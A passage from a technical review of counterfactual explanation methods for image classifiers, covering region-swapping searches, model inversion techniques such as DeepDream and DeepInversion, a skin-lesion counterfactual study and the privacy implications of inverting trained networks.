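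Part of the problem is that ProtoPNet displays its prototypes with coarse heat maps, made by stretching the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph. In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) show a horse prototype whose heat map covers a lower corner of the picture that contains both grass and a photographer's watermark. When they traced the similarity back through the layers to individual pixels, much of it came from the watermark. Someone who learned from the score table that this prototype would have to be absent could not tell from the heat map whether to remove the grass or the watermark.

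### Copying regions from a second image

The method in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) works with an ordinary convolutional classifier. It changes the query by copying a few regions from a distractor image, which is a real image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. The k-d tree variant of Van Looveren and Klaise's method also uses a single real image, but it pulls the whole query towards that image.

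They split the classifier into a feature extractor $f$, which produces a grid of cells, and the remaining layers $g$, which turn the grid into class probabilities. For a query $I$ and a distractor $I'$, the changed grid is

$$f(I^*)=(1-a)\circ f(I)+a\circ P f(I')$$

The matrix $P$ rearranges the distractor's cells, so that a beak in one corner can replace a beak in another. The vector $a$ has a 1 for each cell to be replaced and a 0 for each cell to be kept, and $\circ$ multiplies each cell by its entry in the vector. The aim is to change the label with as few 1s as possible, since otherwise one could replace the entire query with the distractor.

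The number of possible combinations grows very quickly, so Goyal and colleagues make one replacement at a time:

1. Compute the feature grids of the query and the distractor.
2. Copy one distractor cell over one query cell, run the remaining layers and record the probability of the target class. Undo the change and try the next pair. With two grids of 7 by 7 cells, there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs.
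3. Make the replacement that gave the highest probability permanent.
4. Stop if the target class is now more probable than the source class. Otherwise, return to step 2 and leave out the replacements already made.

This search is greedy, so it may miss a pair of replacements that work well together but do little separately. Goyal and colleagues also give a faster version that finds each replacement by gradient descent. On the bird photographs, it picked the same replacement as the full search in about 80% of cases.

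For handwritten digits, the search needed to replace an average of 2.67 cells out of 16. In one example, the background to the left of a stroke became the left-hand stroke of a 4. Bird photographs needed 5.3 replacements out of 49 cells when the target was a species with similar attributes, and 7.4 when it was a random species. The most important cell in the query stayed the same 78% of the time when the distractor image was swapped for another of the same class, but only 42% of the time when the target class changed. This is encouraging because the explanation should depend more on the target class than on the photograph chosen to represent it.

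The method can also help explain mistakes. In one example, a classifier mistook a red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird in a photograph that barely showed the red spot on the bird's wing. Given a distractor image of the correct species, the search copied the red spot from it into the photograph.

However, the classifier assigns the target label to the changed grid, not to a picture. Users see a highlighted region in each photograph, sometimes with a composite made by pasting one region onto the other. The classifier does not label this composite during the search. Each cell in a deep network's grid also contains information about its surroundings, so there may be no photograph that produces the changed grid. Taking the parts from real images therefore does not guarantee that the whole counterfactual is realistic.

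The parts often do not match either. In one of Goyal and colleagues' examples, the search replaces a bird's head with another bird's long legs. The two regions were near the same body part in only 20% of cases, although each was usually near some recognisable part. Hesse and colleagues found the same problem when they tested the search on artificial birds. When the two birds differed in a single part, the search made an average of 1.65 replacements between regions with no part in common if the viewpoint was the same, and 1.3 if it was different. When the birds differed in about four parts, the averages were 2.75 and 2.62. These are counts, not percentages, so they also tend to rise when the search needs more replacements.

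Hesse and colleagues call such swaps semantically meaningless, and to a person they are. But the search selected them because they raised the probability of the target class more than any alternative. The swaps may therefore accurately show that the classifier's representation of birds is not organised by body part.

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people learn. They taught 26 graduate students to tell pairs of bird species apart and gave feedback after mistakes. Students who saw the swapped regions later identified 78.8% of the test birds correctly, compared with 74.3% for students who saw ordinary heat maps and 71.1% for students who learned only that they were wrong. The study was too small to establish the advantage over heat maps.

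### Making the parts match

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, add a semantic-consistency term to the search. A second network $u$, trained on images without labels, gives similar codes to cells that show the same kind of part. For query cell $i$ and distractor cell $j$, the search now maximises

$$\log g_{c'}+\lambda\,\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot u'_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_i\cdot u'_k/\tau}}$$

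where $g_{c'}$ is the probability of the target class after the replacement. The fraction estimates the probability that cell $j$, out of all the distractor's cells, shows the same part as cell $i$. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly it favours the best match, and $\lambda$, which they set to 0.4, is the weight of the new term.

Suppose that replacing a head with legs raises the target probability to 60%, and the probability that the two parts match is 2%. Replacing a beak with a beak raises the target probability to only 45%, but the match probability is 50%. The first option scores −2.08 and the second −1.08, so the search selects the beak. Without the new term, it would have selected the legs.

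Vandenhende and colleagues also let the search take cells from several distractor images. This makes a good match more likely but multiplies the number of pairs to test. They therefore compute the matching term first, since it takes little computation, and run the classifier only on the tenth of the pairs that match best. The table shows the effect of each change on the bird photographs.

| Version of the search | Replacements with matching parts | Replacements needed | Time (s) |
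|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With the semantic term | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several distractors | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both and the preselection | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

On its own, the semantic term makes the counterfactual less sparse because it rules out some of the most effective replacements. Adding more distractors as well makes the counterfactual sparser than it was without either change. Even in the best version, almost two thirds of the replacements still pair different parts.

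The choice of the second network strongly affects how often the exchanged parts match. With a single distractor, the bird classifier's own features produced matching parts in only 10.1% of replacements, compared with 22.0% for the network trained without labels. A detector trained on labelled body parts did only slightly better than the unlabelled network, at 22.2%. The classifier has learned to separate different kinds of beak, so its features are poorly suited to recognising that two different beaks are the same body part.

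Vandenhende and colleagues argue that the explanation remains faithful because the second network never affects the classifier's predictions. This is true of any given replacement, but the second network influences which replacements the user sees. If the classifier responds to long legs where a head should be, the semantic term makes the explanation less likely to show it.

Matching parts seem to help with teaching. Vandenhende and colleagues trained crowd workers by showing them the highlighted regions with everything else blurred. The workers then identified 80.5% of birds correctly, compared with 76.7% after training on Goyal and colleagues' regions. On image pairs selected because Vandenhende and colleagues' method matched parts much better, the figures were 82.1% and 64.3%. The selection favours their method, but the drop from 76.7% to 64.3% suggests that mismatched parts confuse learners.

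### Two refinements from November 2025

Even with the term for matching parts, the search can exchange one patch of sky for another. Zhang and colleagues' *Semantic Prioritization* method uses weighted segmentation to prevent this. Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, outlines the animal in each photograph, and the search ignores every cell outside the outline. A heat map then ranks the remaining cells of the query by their importance to the classifier, and the search tries the most important ones first.

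The gains over Vandenhende and colleagues' method are mostly small. On bird photographs with a ResNet-50 classifier, the average number of replacements fell from 3.2 to 3.0. The share of replacements with matching parts was 29.1% in the main comparison and about 31% in a further test, compared with 30.2% for the older method. Speed improved most clearly, with total computing time falling from 65 to 32 minutes in one comparison.

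The outlines also make the explanations less faithful to the classifier. If a classifier recognises a seabird partly by the water behind it, a search confined to the bird cannot show this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the outside model may make the method less interpretable. They also guided Segment Anything with the datasets' annotations of body parts, which users with other images may not have. They used the same annotations to measure how often replacements fall near a body part, so the method's improvement on that measure is partly due to the annotations having guided the segmentation.

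Their other method, from *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025), explains misclassified images using what they call saliency partition. It dampens the features around each cell and records how much the prediction falls. This roughly approximates the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over all possible combinations of the other features. The search takes the cell with the largest contribution and replaces it with one of the most influential cells from 20 correctly classified images. It favors a replacement that resembles the old cell and raises the probability of the correct class, and it repeats the process until the classifier predicts the correct class. Two heat maps then show the regions that supported the wrong class and those that support the correct one. In one example, the classifier called a cactus wren a roadrunner because of the bird's head, while its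 feet supported the correct label.

An explanation took 5.2 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 for Goyal and colleagues' method. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the heat maps with a deletion test, which blurs the highlighted pixels first and measures how much of the classifier's confidence remains, so lower scores are better. For birds and ResNet-50, they report their method's score as 10.27 in one table and 9.27 in another. The score without saliency partition was 10.14, so the partition helped if 9.27 is right but slightly hurt if 10.27 is. It improved the score on the opposite test, which restores highlighted pixels to a blurred image, from 41.71 to 43.02. Neither test measures the quality of the counterfactual.

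### Evidence from positive scans

In September 2026, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues applied a related idea to medical images in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. Their method turns an image that a classifier labels healthy into one that it labels diseased. They object that Goyal and colleagues' search does not explain why a particular region changes the label, so they first look for the pixels that cause the classifier's positive diagnoses.

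A program called ReX does this by covering parts of a positive image, usually with black, and checking whether the diagnosis changes. It repeats the test with smaller and smaller parts and ranks the pixels by their influence. A "sufficient explanation" is a minimal set of pixels that preserves the diagnosis when everything else is covered. In a "complete explanation", covering those pixels also changes the diagnosis.

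Given a healthy-looking scan, the method finds the most similar positive image, looks up its explanation and sorts the pixel values in that explanation. It then places a small rectangle on the scan, either at the explanation's position in the positive image or wherever a clinician chooses, and moves the pixel values inside it step by step towards the sorted values. If the label has not changed by the time the image reaches a distance limit, the method tries a larger rectangle. A final step can smooth the edges.

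The sorted list keeps the brightness of the tumour's pixels but discards their arrangement, so the method transfers little of the tumour's shape or texture. If the classifier relied on shape or texture in the positive scan, the change may work for a different reason.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative, correctly or not. They compared it with GANterfactual, which uses a generative adversarial network, and MoPaDi, which uses a diffusion model. A counterfactual counted as a success only if it changed the label and stayed within a given distance of the original. They measured distance in four ways, including LPIPS, which uses a neural network to approximate how different two images look to people.

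With complete explanations, the method succeeded on 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and on 67% of the skin images within 0.48. At small distances it did better than both generative methods, GANterfactual and MoPaDi. On the skin images, both had higher success rates when larger changes were allowed, as did a simple baseline that pasted the whole explanation into the image. GANterfactual changed the label of most brain scans, but every image it produced was further from its original in pixel distance than 99% of pairs of different scans are from each other. Its outputs were also much more alike than the original scans were, which suggests that it had learned a single transformation that worked on almost every scan.

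This is good evidence that the method makes smaller changes, but the comparison favours it. The search starts with a small rectangle and stops as soon as the label changes, while the generative methods can redraw the entire image. Kelly and colleagues trained the generative methods with their default settings, which may not suit such small datasets. They did not measure realism, which they consider unnecessary for auditing a classifier. They argue that an auditor needs to know if a small change that looks nothing like a tumour leads the classifier to diagnose one.

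But an ordinary adversarial attack also reveals such weaknesses, and would probably need even smaller changes. The advantage of Kelly and colleagues' method must come from its link to pixels that mattered in real positive images. An attack confined to the same rectangle could have tested this, but their comparison did not include one. The method also needs varied positive examples, and they have not yet tested whether clinicians find its images useful.

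## Inverting a classifier: from feature visualisation to the first skin-lesion counterfactuals

Copying regions requires real photographs of the target class, and prototype guidance requires a sample of the data and usually an encoder. Model inversion is an attempt to work without these, using only the trained network. Researchers first used inversion to find out what networks respond to, then to make training images for other networks. By 2020, one group had applied it to counterfactuals, using photographs of skin lesions.

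### Many images share the same features

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, asked how much of a photograph one can recover from its features. Let $\Phi$ be the part of a network up to some layer and $x_0$ a photograph. Starting from random noise, they used gradient descent to look for

$$\arg\min_x\;\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_0)\rVert^2+\lambda R(x)$$

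where $R$ is an image prior. The result is a pre-image, an image with nearly the same features as the photograph.

The problem is ill-posed, meaning it has no unique solution. Their network, a version of the early image classifier AlexNet, takes in 227 by 227 colour pixels, or 154,587 numbers, and its last layer produces 1,000 scores. They recovered five pictures from the scores of one photograph. A person can easily tell these pictures apart, but the network treats them as practically the same.

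A toy network with two neighbouring pixels as input and their sum as its only feature has the same problem. If the query is (0.9, 0.1), the feature is 1, but it is also 1 for (0.5, 0.5), (0.2, 0.8) and (30, −29), so the feature alone does not determine the query. A prior fills in the missing information, but it can do so wrongly. One that penalises extreme brightness rules out (30, −29), and one that favours smooth images selects (0.5, 0.5), which is a reasonable guess but not the query.

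Mahendran and Vedaldi used both kinds of prior. Their smoothness prior is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\sum_{p}\bigl(h_p^2+v_p^2\bigr)^{\beta/2}$$

Here $h_p$ is the difference in brightness between pixel $p$ and the pixel to its right, and $v_p$ is the difference between $p$ and the pixel below it. With $\beta=1$, a single jump from black (0) to white (1) along a row adds 1 to the penalty, and so do four steps of 0.25. The prior therefore penalises sudden jumps no more than gradual changes, and the reconstructions had isolated spikes. With $\beta=2$, the jump still adds 1, but the four steps add only 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. The spikes disappeared, and the edges of objects became washed out.

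The early layers keep nearly all the information in the photograph. Pre-images from the convolutional layers look like slightly blurred copies of it. Those from the last few layers contain recognisable parts in the wrong places, and in one case a single flamingo appears as several, at different positions and sizes.

Pre-images from the last layer matched the target features more closely with a weak prior than with a strong one (an average error of 5.3% against 8.5%). When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the prior very weak, the features still matched, but the images hardly resembled anything natural. They concluded that networks have "strong non-natural confounders", which are closely related to adversarial examples.

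### DeepDream

One can also choose a class and leave the features free. In *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), three Google engineers started from noise and adjusted the image until a network classified it as a banana. This worked badly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as in photographs. The method is usually called DeepDream, after the code they released two weeks later, *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015).

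The images could expose a flaw in what a network had learned. The generated dumbbells had a muscular arm attached, and Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the training photographs had rarely or never shown a dumbbell on its own. Researchers hope to get this sort of hypothesis from a counterfactual, and DeepDream's images led to it without a query image.

DeepDream can also start from a photograph and strengthen whatever a chosen layer already responds to. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more like one at every step. However, the procedure does not constrain the rest of the photograph to stay the same, and towers and pagodas tend to appear along the horizon.

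### An untrained network as the prior

Total variation captures only the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be similar. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, got better-looking reconstructions by training a second network to turn features back into images. However, some of what appears in these reconstructions comes from the second network's training images, and people raise the same objection to explanations from image generators.

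Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, found a way to use a second network without training it on any images. They feed fixed random noise $z$ into a convolutional network $g_\theta$ with random weights $\theta$ and treat its output as the image. The search then adjusts the weights instead of the pixels:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\lVert\Phi(g_\theta(z))-\Phi(x_0)\rVert^2,\qquad x^*=g_{\theta^*}(z)$$

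This helps because the network fits an image's structure faster than its noise, although the default version has two million weights and can eventually reproduce almost any image. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, so patches in different parts of its output tend to resemble each other. When Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the network to a photograph, the error fell much faster than it did for white noise or for the same photograph with its pixels shuffled. Stopping early therefore gives an image with the structure of the target and little of the noise. When they restored a photograph damaged by compression, most of the damage had gone after 2,400 steps, but it was back after 50,000.

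Ulyanov and colleagues also used the deep image prior to invert AlexNet. From the deep layers, it gave images in which the object was often still recognisable, while total variation gave noisy images and Dosovitskiy and Brox's trained network tended to return blurred averages. The paper shows these results as examples, without scores. Each image made with the prior took several minutes on a graphics card.

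The deep image prior favours images with natural texture and structure, but it does not encode what a face or a skin lesion looks like. It therefore favours a smooth, well-structured image of something impossible as much as a real photograph.

### DeepInversion and the statistics a network keeps

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, noticed that the batch-normalisation layers in many classifiers already contain a summary of the training images. During training, the network processes images in batches. After a convolution, a batch-normalisation layer takes each channel (the responses of one filter across the image), subtracts its mean over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. The finished network may have to classify a single image, with no batch to average over, so the layer keeps a running average of the means and variances during training for the network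 to use later.

The method, DeepInversion, adds a term to DeepDream's objective that compares a batch of synthetic images $\hat{x}$ with these values:

$$R_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x})=\sum_l\lVert\mu_l(\hat{x})-\hat{\mu}_l\rVert_2+\sum_l\lVert\sigma_l^2(\hat{x})-\hat{\sigma}_l^2\rVert_2$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the channel means and variances in layer $l$ over the synthetic batch, and $\hat{\mu}_l$ and $\hat{\sigma}_l^2$ are the stored ones. The full objective is the sum of this term, the classification loss for the chosen classes, total variation and a penalty on large pixel values.

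Suppose a channel responds to orange fur and has a stored mean of 0.2. When DeepDream generates a tiger, it may cover the whole picture in fur, because more fur raises the tiger score. If this happens in every image in the batch and the channel's mean rises to 5, the new term penalises the difference of 4.8. In the early layers, the term constrains colours and edges in this way, and in the deep layers it constrains how often parts of objects occur.

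ResNet-50, a standard photograph classifier, has 26,560 such channels, so 53,120 stored means and variances summarise the roughly 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet. This very coarse summary omits which channels respond together and how the classes differ. Yin and colleagues also assume that each channel's responses follow a bell curve, in which case a mean and a variance would be enough to describe them. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) examined real responses in *VITAL* and found that they often do not follow one.

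Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, normally have no such summary to match, because their layer normalisation keeps no running statistics. *Beyond Statistical Priors* (2026) therefore first computes the means and variances of a transformer's features by passing 50,000 real training images through the network. *InvCoSS* (2025), a method for medical images, computes these statistics at the end of training, while the data are still available. Someone who receives only the finished transformer cannot use either approach, because both need training images.

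### What the synthetic images were good for

Yin and colleagues wanted to train new networks without the original data, not to explain classifiers. They did this mainly by distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a trained "teacher". The table gives the accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs of students trained only on synthetic images. Guessing would give 10%.

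| Images made with | Teacher VGG-11, student VGG-11 | Teacher ResNet-34, student ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| The same, with simple image priors (DeepDream) | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| The same, with stored statistics (DeepInversion) | 84.2% | 91.4% |
| The same, with a competition term | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy of the teacher | 92.3% | 95.4% |

The competition term favours images on which teacher and student disagree, so that new batches differ from earlier ones, but most of the improvement comes from the stored statistics. Students trained on images optimised only for the teacher's label (first row) learned almost nothing about real photographs.

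On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues generated 140,000 images from a ResNet-50 with 77.3% accuracy and trained a fresh copy of the network on them. The copy reached 73.8% after 250 passes through the data, but they give no result with real images for a run of that length. In shorter runs of 90 passes, real photographs worked better than the synthetic images, even when they came from MS COCO, an unrelated collection. The copy reached 68.0% with the synthetic images, 76.1% with 215,000 ImageNet photographs and 72.3% with 127,000 MS COCO photographs.

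They also used the images to repair a ResNet-50 after removing a fifth of its filters, which had cut its accuracy to 16.6%. Retraining on synthetic images raised this to 73.3%, compared with 74.9% using 100,000 real photographs. They then used the images to add 200 bird species to a 1,000-class network while preserving its ability to recognise the old classes. The average accuracy on old and new classes was 67.6% with synthetic images and 69.1% with real images of the old classes. Where old and new classes resembled each other, the synthetic images gave no advantage over an earlier method.

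It is less clear how much a person can learn from DeepInversion's images. In Yin and colleagues' test, other ImageNet classifiers gave the intended label to between 80% and 94% of the images made from a ResNet-50, compared with 7% to 28% for DeepDream, so the images are not adversarial examples tailored to one network. But those classifiers had all learned from the same photographs as the ResNet-50, and may have picked up the same textures and colours. Görgün and colleagues showed DeepInversion's images to CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions. CLIP recognised 29.9% of those made from a ResNet-50 and 10.0% of those from a DenseNet-121, another convolutional classifier, compared with about 70% of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues' own method, which matches whole distributions of responses, reached 66.6% and 58.7%, but it takes those distributions from real images, so it solves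 an easier problem.

### Why an image of a class is not a counterfactual

If a user asks why a classifier labelled a photograph "mole" and not "melanoma", DeepInversion can generate an image of a melanoma, but that image will differ from the photograph in many ways unrelated to the diagnosis. Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* that DeepDream and DeepInversion both draw an arbitrary image from the whole distribution, while a counterfactual has to come from the neighbourhood of the query.

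Starting the search from the query instead of from noise does not solve the problem, because the nearest image with the new label is usually an adversarial example. The stored statistics do not help much either, because they describe an average over many images of all classes, and a single real photograph can be far from that average. For example, a photograph of a polar bear on snow is whiter than most of ImageNet, and penalising that difference would needlessly push the image away from the query. Consistent with this, Görgün and colleagues found DeepInversion highly sensitive to batch size.

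Pre-images have the opposite shortcoming. They stay close to a particular photograph, but because they reproduce its features, they normally keep its label too. An obvious next step is to combine the two approaches by preserving the query's features at an early layer while optimising for a different class at the output.

### The skin-lesion study

In *Using Deep Image Priors to Generate Counterfactual Explanations*, Narayanaswamy, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2020) did this with photographs from the ISIC 2018 challenge, a public competition in diagnosing skin lesions. The collection has 10,015 close-up images in seven diagnostic groups, including melanoma, ordinary moles (melanocytic nevi) and basal cell carcinoma. They trained a ResNet-18 on 90% of the images and kept the rest for evaluation.

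Their counterfactual $x$ is the output of an untrained U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input in several stages and enlarges it again, with shortcuts between stages of the same size. As with the deep image prior, the input is random noise and the search adjusts the weights. It runs for 5,000 steps on

$$\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_0)\rVert+0.02\,M(x)+0.1\,L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y_t)$$

The first term keeps the features of the counterfactual close to those of the query $x_0$. $\Phi$ is the first residual block of the classifier, one of the four groups of layers in the main part of a ResNet-18. Early layers discard little information about the image, as Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions showed for AlexNet, so the term constrains the lesion's position, outline and colour almost as tightly as a pixel distance would. A deeper layer would constrain them less, and the lesion might reappear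 in a different place, as the flamingos did.

The last term is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the target class $y_t$, which falls as the probability of that class rises. The middle term, $M$, is new. It is meant to keep the image looking like a plausible skin lesion, and it relies on a small additional network called a loss estimator.

### A network that predicts the classifier's errors

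A classifier's loss on an image measures its error, and computing it requires the correct label. A loss estimator predicts the loss from the image alone. Yoo and Kweon (2019) introduced the design in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*. Labelling images costs money, so they wanted to find the images that the classifier probably got wrong and have people label those first.

In the skin-lesion study, the estimator takes the features from all four residual blocks of the classifier. It passes each set through a layer of 128 units, joins the results and produces one number, the estimated loss $\hat{\ell}$.

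Training the estimator to reproduce the exact loss works badly, as Yoo and Kweon discovered. The classifier's losses shrink throughout training, and the estimator spends its effort on following the general level. They therefore trained it to put pairs of images in the right order:

$$\max\bigl(0,\;-s_{ij}(\hat{\ell}_i-\hat{\ell}_j)+\gamma\bigr)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if image $i$ has the higher true loss and −1 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a margin, usually 1. Suppose two lesions have true losses of 2.0 and 0.3, and the estimator gives 0.5 and 0.9. The order is wrong, and the penalty is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. It reaches zero once the estimate for the first lesion is at least 1 higher than that for the second. (Narayanaswamy and colleagues print 0 where Yoo and Kweon have −1. The estimator can still learn from that version if every pair occurs in both orders, but it may be a misprint, since Thiagarajan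 and colleagues have −1 in their 2021 paper.)

The regulariser $M(x)$ is the distance between the estimated loss of the counterfactual and a low target value. The estimator has learned only to rank losses, so its estimates have no fixed scale, and the user presumably has to choose the target by looking at estimates for ordinary images.

A high estimated loss is meant to mark an image as unlike the training data. Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020) give some evidence for this in *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts*. An estimator trained on MNIST assigned high losses to digits from another collection when the handwriting was unlike anything in MNIST. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the average estimated loss rose steadily with the severity of image corruption.

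But loss does not measure realism, since a real lesion that doctors find hard to classify will have a high loss and a caricature of a melanoma may have a low one. The regulariser should therefore favour clear-cut members of the target class over borderline ones, much as a prototype does. The estimator is also a neural network with its own gradients, so a search that can fool the classifier might fool the estimator too.

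Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, raise a more basic doubt about the loss estimator. Any classifier that returns probabilities already implies an estimate of its loss. With two classes, for example, a probability of 0.9 implies an expected squared error of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. They prove that a separate loss predictor can do noticeably better than this only where the classifier's probabilities are systematically wrong for some recognisable group of inputs. For a well-calibrated classifier, the estimator would therefore add little to the cross-entropy term, which already rewards confident predictions. However, their theorem covers inputs from the distribution under study, and a counterfactual search easily leaves the region of real images. If the estimator helps, it probably does so outside that region, where no theorem guarantees its accuracy.

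The estimator also limits who can use the method. It is trained together with the classifier, and Thiagarajan and colleagues specify in their 2020 paper that the errors of both networks adjust the classifier's weights. The user needs the classifier's internal features and gradients, and its makers must have built an estimator into it, although Narayanaswamy and colleagues describe their classifier as a black box and assume that the user has no training data. For an ordinary classifier, somebody with labelled data would have to add an estimator.

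### What changed in the lesions

Before making counterfactuals, Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested the regulariser on plain pre-images. For intact lesion photographs it made little difference, improving the reconstruction by about 0.5 to 1 decibel on the usual scale for image quality, which is an 11% to 21% reduction in mean squared error. For photographs they had cropped or blurred, the deep image prior alone reproduced the damage. With the loss estimator added, the search produced an image closer to an intact lesion.

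They then asked for a different diagnosis. Without the estimator, the label changed, but the image changed imperceptibly, and almost always on the skin around the lesion. These are adversarial examples, and the deep image prior did not prevent them. This is not very surprising, because the U-Net can reproduce the query well, and slightly adjusting its many weights is then enough to change the label.

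With the estimator, the changes fell on the lesion itself. Narayanaswamy and colleagues say these changes agree with the ABCD signs that doctors look for (asymmetry, border, colour and diameter). They suggest that such images could also help forecast how a lesion might develop, but the study does not test this. The classifier learned from single photographs, which do not show how lesions change over time.

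The evidence for the counterfactuals consists of a handful of example images with maps of the changed pixels. The study reports no flip rate, no measure of proximity or realism, and no comparison with methods that use a generative model. The authors themselves judged that the counterfactuals agree with the ABCD signs, and no dermatologists rated the images. The examples do show a clear difference between the two versions of the search, which can reasonably be attributed to the regulariser because nothing else differs between them. How often this difference appears across the other lesions is unknown.

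The examples also do not settle which version is more faithful. The classifier is sensitive to the faint changes in the surrounding skin, but the regularised search avoids them, so it could also hide a reliance on a ruler or a pen mark beside the lesion. One could test this by planting a mark in the training photographs, as Bender and colleagues did with their copyright tag.

The method uses only the classifier, an estimator that takes the classifier's features as input, and a U-Net that has not been trained on any other image. A convincing change to the lesion is therefore better evidence that the information was in the classifier than the same change from a generator trained on lesions would be.

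### Inversion and privacy

Privacy is one of the main reasons for working without the training data. Yin and colleagues point out that an organisation may be willing to share a trained model but not the images it was trained on, and hospitals are an obvious example. Yet inversion works only to the extent that the network has retained information about those images, so the better it works, the less safe it is to assume that sharing the model keeps them private.

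Security researchers study the same kind of optimisation as a threat. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it usually recovers representative examples or attributes, or some of the training records, and rarely the whole training set. How much a representative example reveals about individuals depends on the classes. A typical melanoma image recovered from a skin-lesion classifier identifies no patient, because the class covers many patients, but each class in a face-recognition system may be one person, in which case a typical image of the class is a likeness of that person. Defences exist, but the survey describes a trade-off between protecting the data and keeping the model useful.

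Stored features and outputs can also be sensitive. Dosovitskiy and Brox reconstructed the colours and rough outlines of a photograph from the class probabilities a network assigned to it. A clinic that deletes a patient's photograph but keeps the full list of probabilities may therefore unknowingly retain some of the photograph's content.

Many kinds of explanation can also leak information about the training data, as Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) found in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 57 studies. They classify counterfactuals as explanations by example, which breach privacy most directly when the example is a real record. By that standard, showing a user patches of other patients' scans is a clearer risk than showing a lesion image produced by inversion. However, Narayanaswamy and colleagues did not check whether their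 counterfactuals resembled particular training images.

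## DISC: counterfactuals by deep model inversion

In 2021, *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* introduced DISC (Deep Inversion for Synthesizing Counterfactuals). Thiagarajan and colleagues, much the same group that published the skin-lesion study a year earlier, extended that study's method to faces and measured the results. DISC is meant for people who have a trained classifier but, perhaps for privacy reasons, neither its training images nor a generative model. As in Narayanaswamy and colleagues' method, an untrained network produces the image. DISC adds another type of network for producing the image, another way of keeping the image realistic, and a schedule that unfreezes the network one layer at a time.

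### The objective

Write $x_0$ for the query, $g_\theta$ for the drawing network with weights $\theta$, and $x$ for the image it draws. DISC looks for the weights that minimise

$$\lambda_1\sum_l\lVert\Phi_l(x)-\Phi_l(x_0)\rVert_2+\lambda_2\,M(x)+\lambda_3\,L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y_t)$$

The first term compares the classifier's features for the counterfactual and the query, where $\Phi_l$ gives the features at layer $l$, to preserve the person, pose and background. The middle term, $M$, penalises images that lie far from the data manifold. The last term is again the cross-entropy for the target class $y_t$. The three weights $\lambda$ balance the terms.

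The first and last terms can conflict. The skin-lesion study compared features only at the classifier's first residual block, but a sum over layers may include deep ones, whose features largely determine the label. Suppose the last hidden layer has two features, and the lead of "not smiling" over "smiling" is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. The weights (3, 4) have length 5, so an image that closes a lead of 10 must move the features by at least 10/5 = 2. That minimum is the same for a real smile and for an adversarial pattern. Distances in the early layers do differ between the two, but they are smaller for the change that disturbs edges and colours less, which is usually the adversarial one.

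The first term could instead measure the distance between pixels. Thiagarajan and colleagues tried both versions on unsmiling faces, with "smiling" as the target. With a weak image prior (total variation and a penalty on large pixel values), comparing features gave visibly better pictures. With the deep image prior, the difference disappeared. Neither version produced a recognisable smile. They recommend comparing features because the pixel version was more prone to tiny, irrelevant changes that flipped the label.

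This recommendation is based on example faces, because all the scores in their results table come from the feature version. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) suggests that the choice matters less than it seems. It looks for changes that would make an unsure classifier confident, and compares gradient descent on pixels and on features with three autoencoder-based methods. It reports that only the autoencoder methods produce realistic images.

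### A network that turns positions into colours

DISC can generate its images with a deep image prior, as before, or with an implicit neural representation (INR). An INR is a network that stores a single image by mapping each position, given as two numbers between 0 and 1, to the amounts of red, green and blue at that position. Generating an image of 96 by 96 pixels requires evaluating the network at 9,216 positions, whereas the deep image prior produces the whole image at once.

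A network that receives raw positions tends to draw blurs, because neighbouring pixels have almost identical inputs and therefore get almost identical colours. DISC first converts each position $v$ into a set of waves, known as Fourier features:

$$z(v)=\bigl[a_1\cos(2\pi\,b_1\cdot v),\;a_1\sin(2\pi\,b_1\cdot v),\;a_2\cos(2\pi\,b_2\cdot v),\;\ldots\bigr]$$

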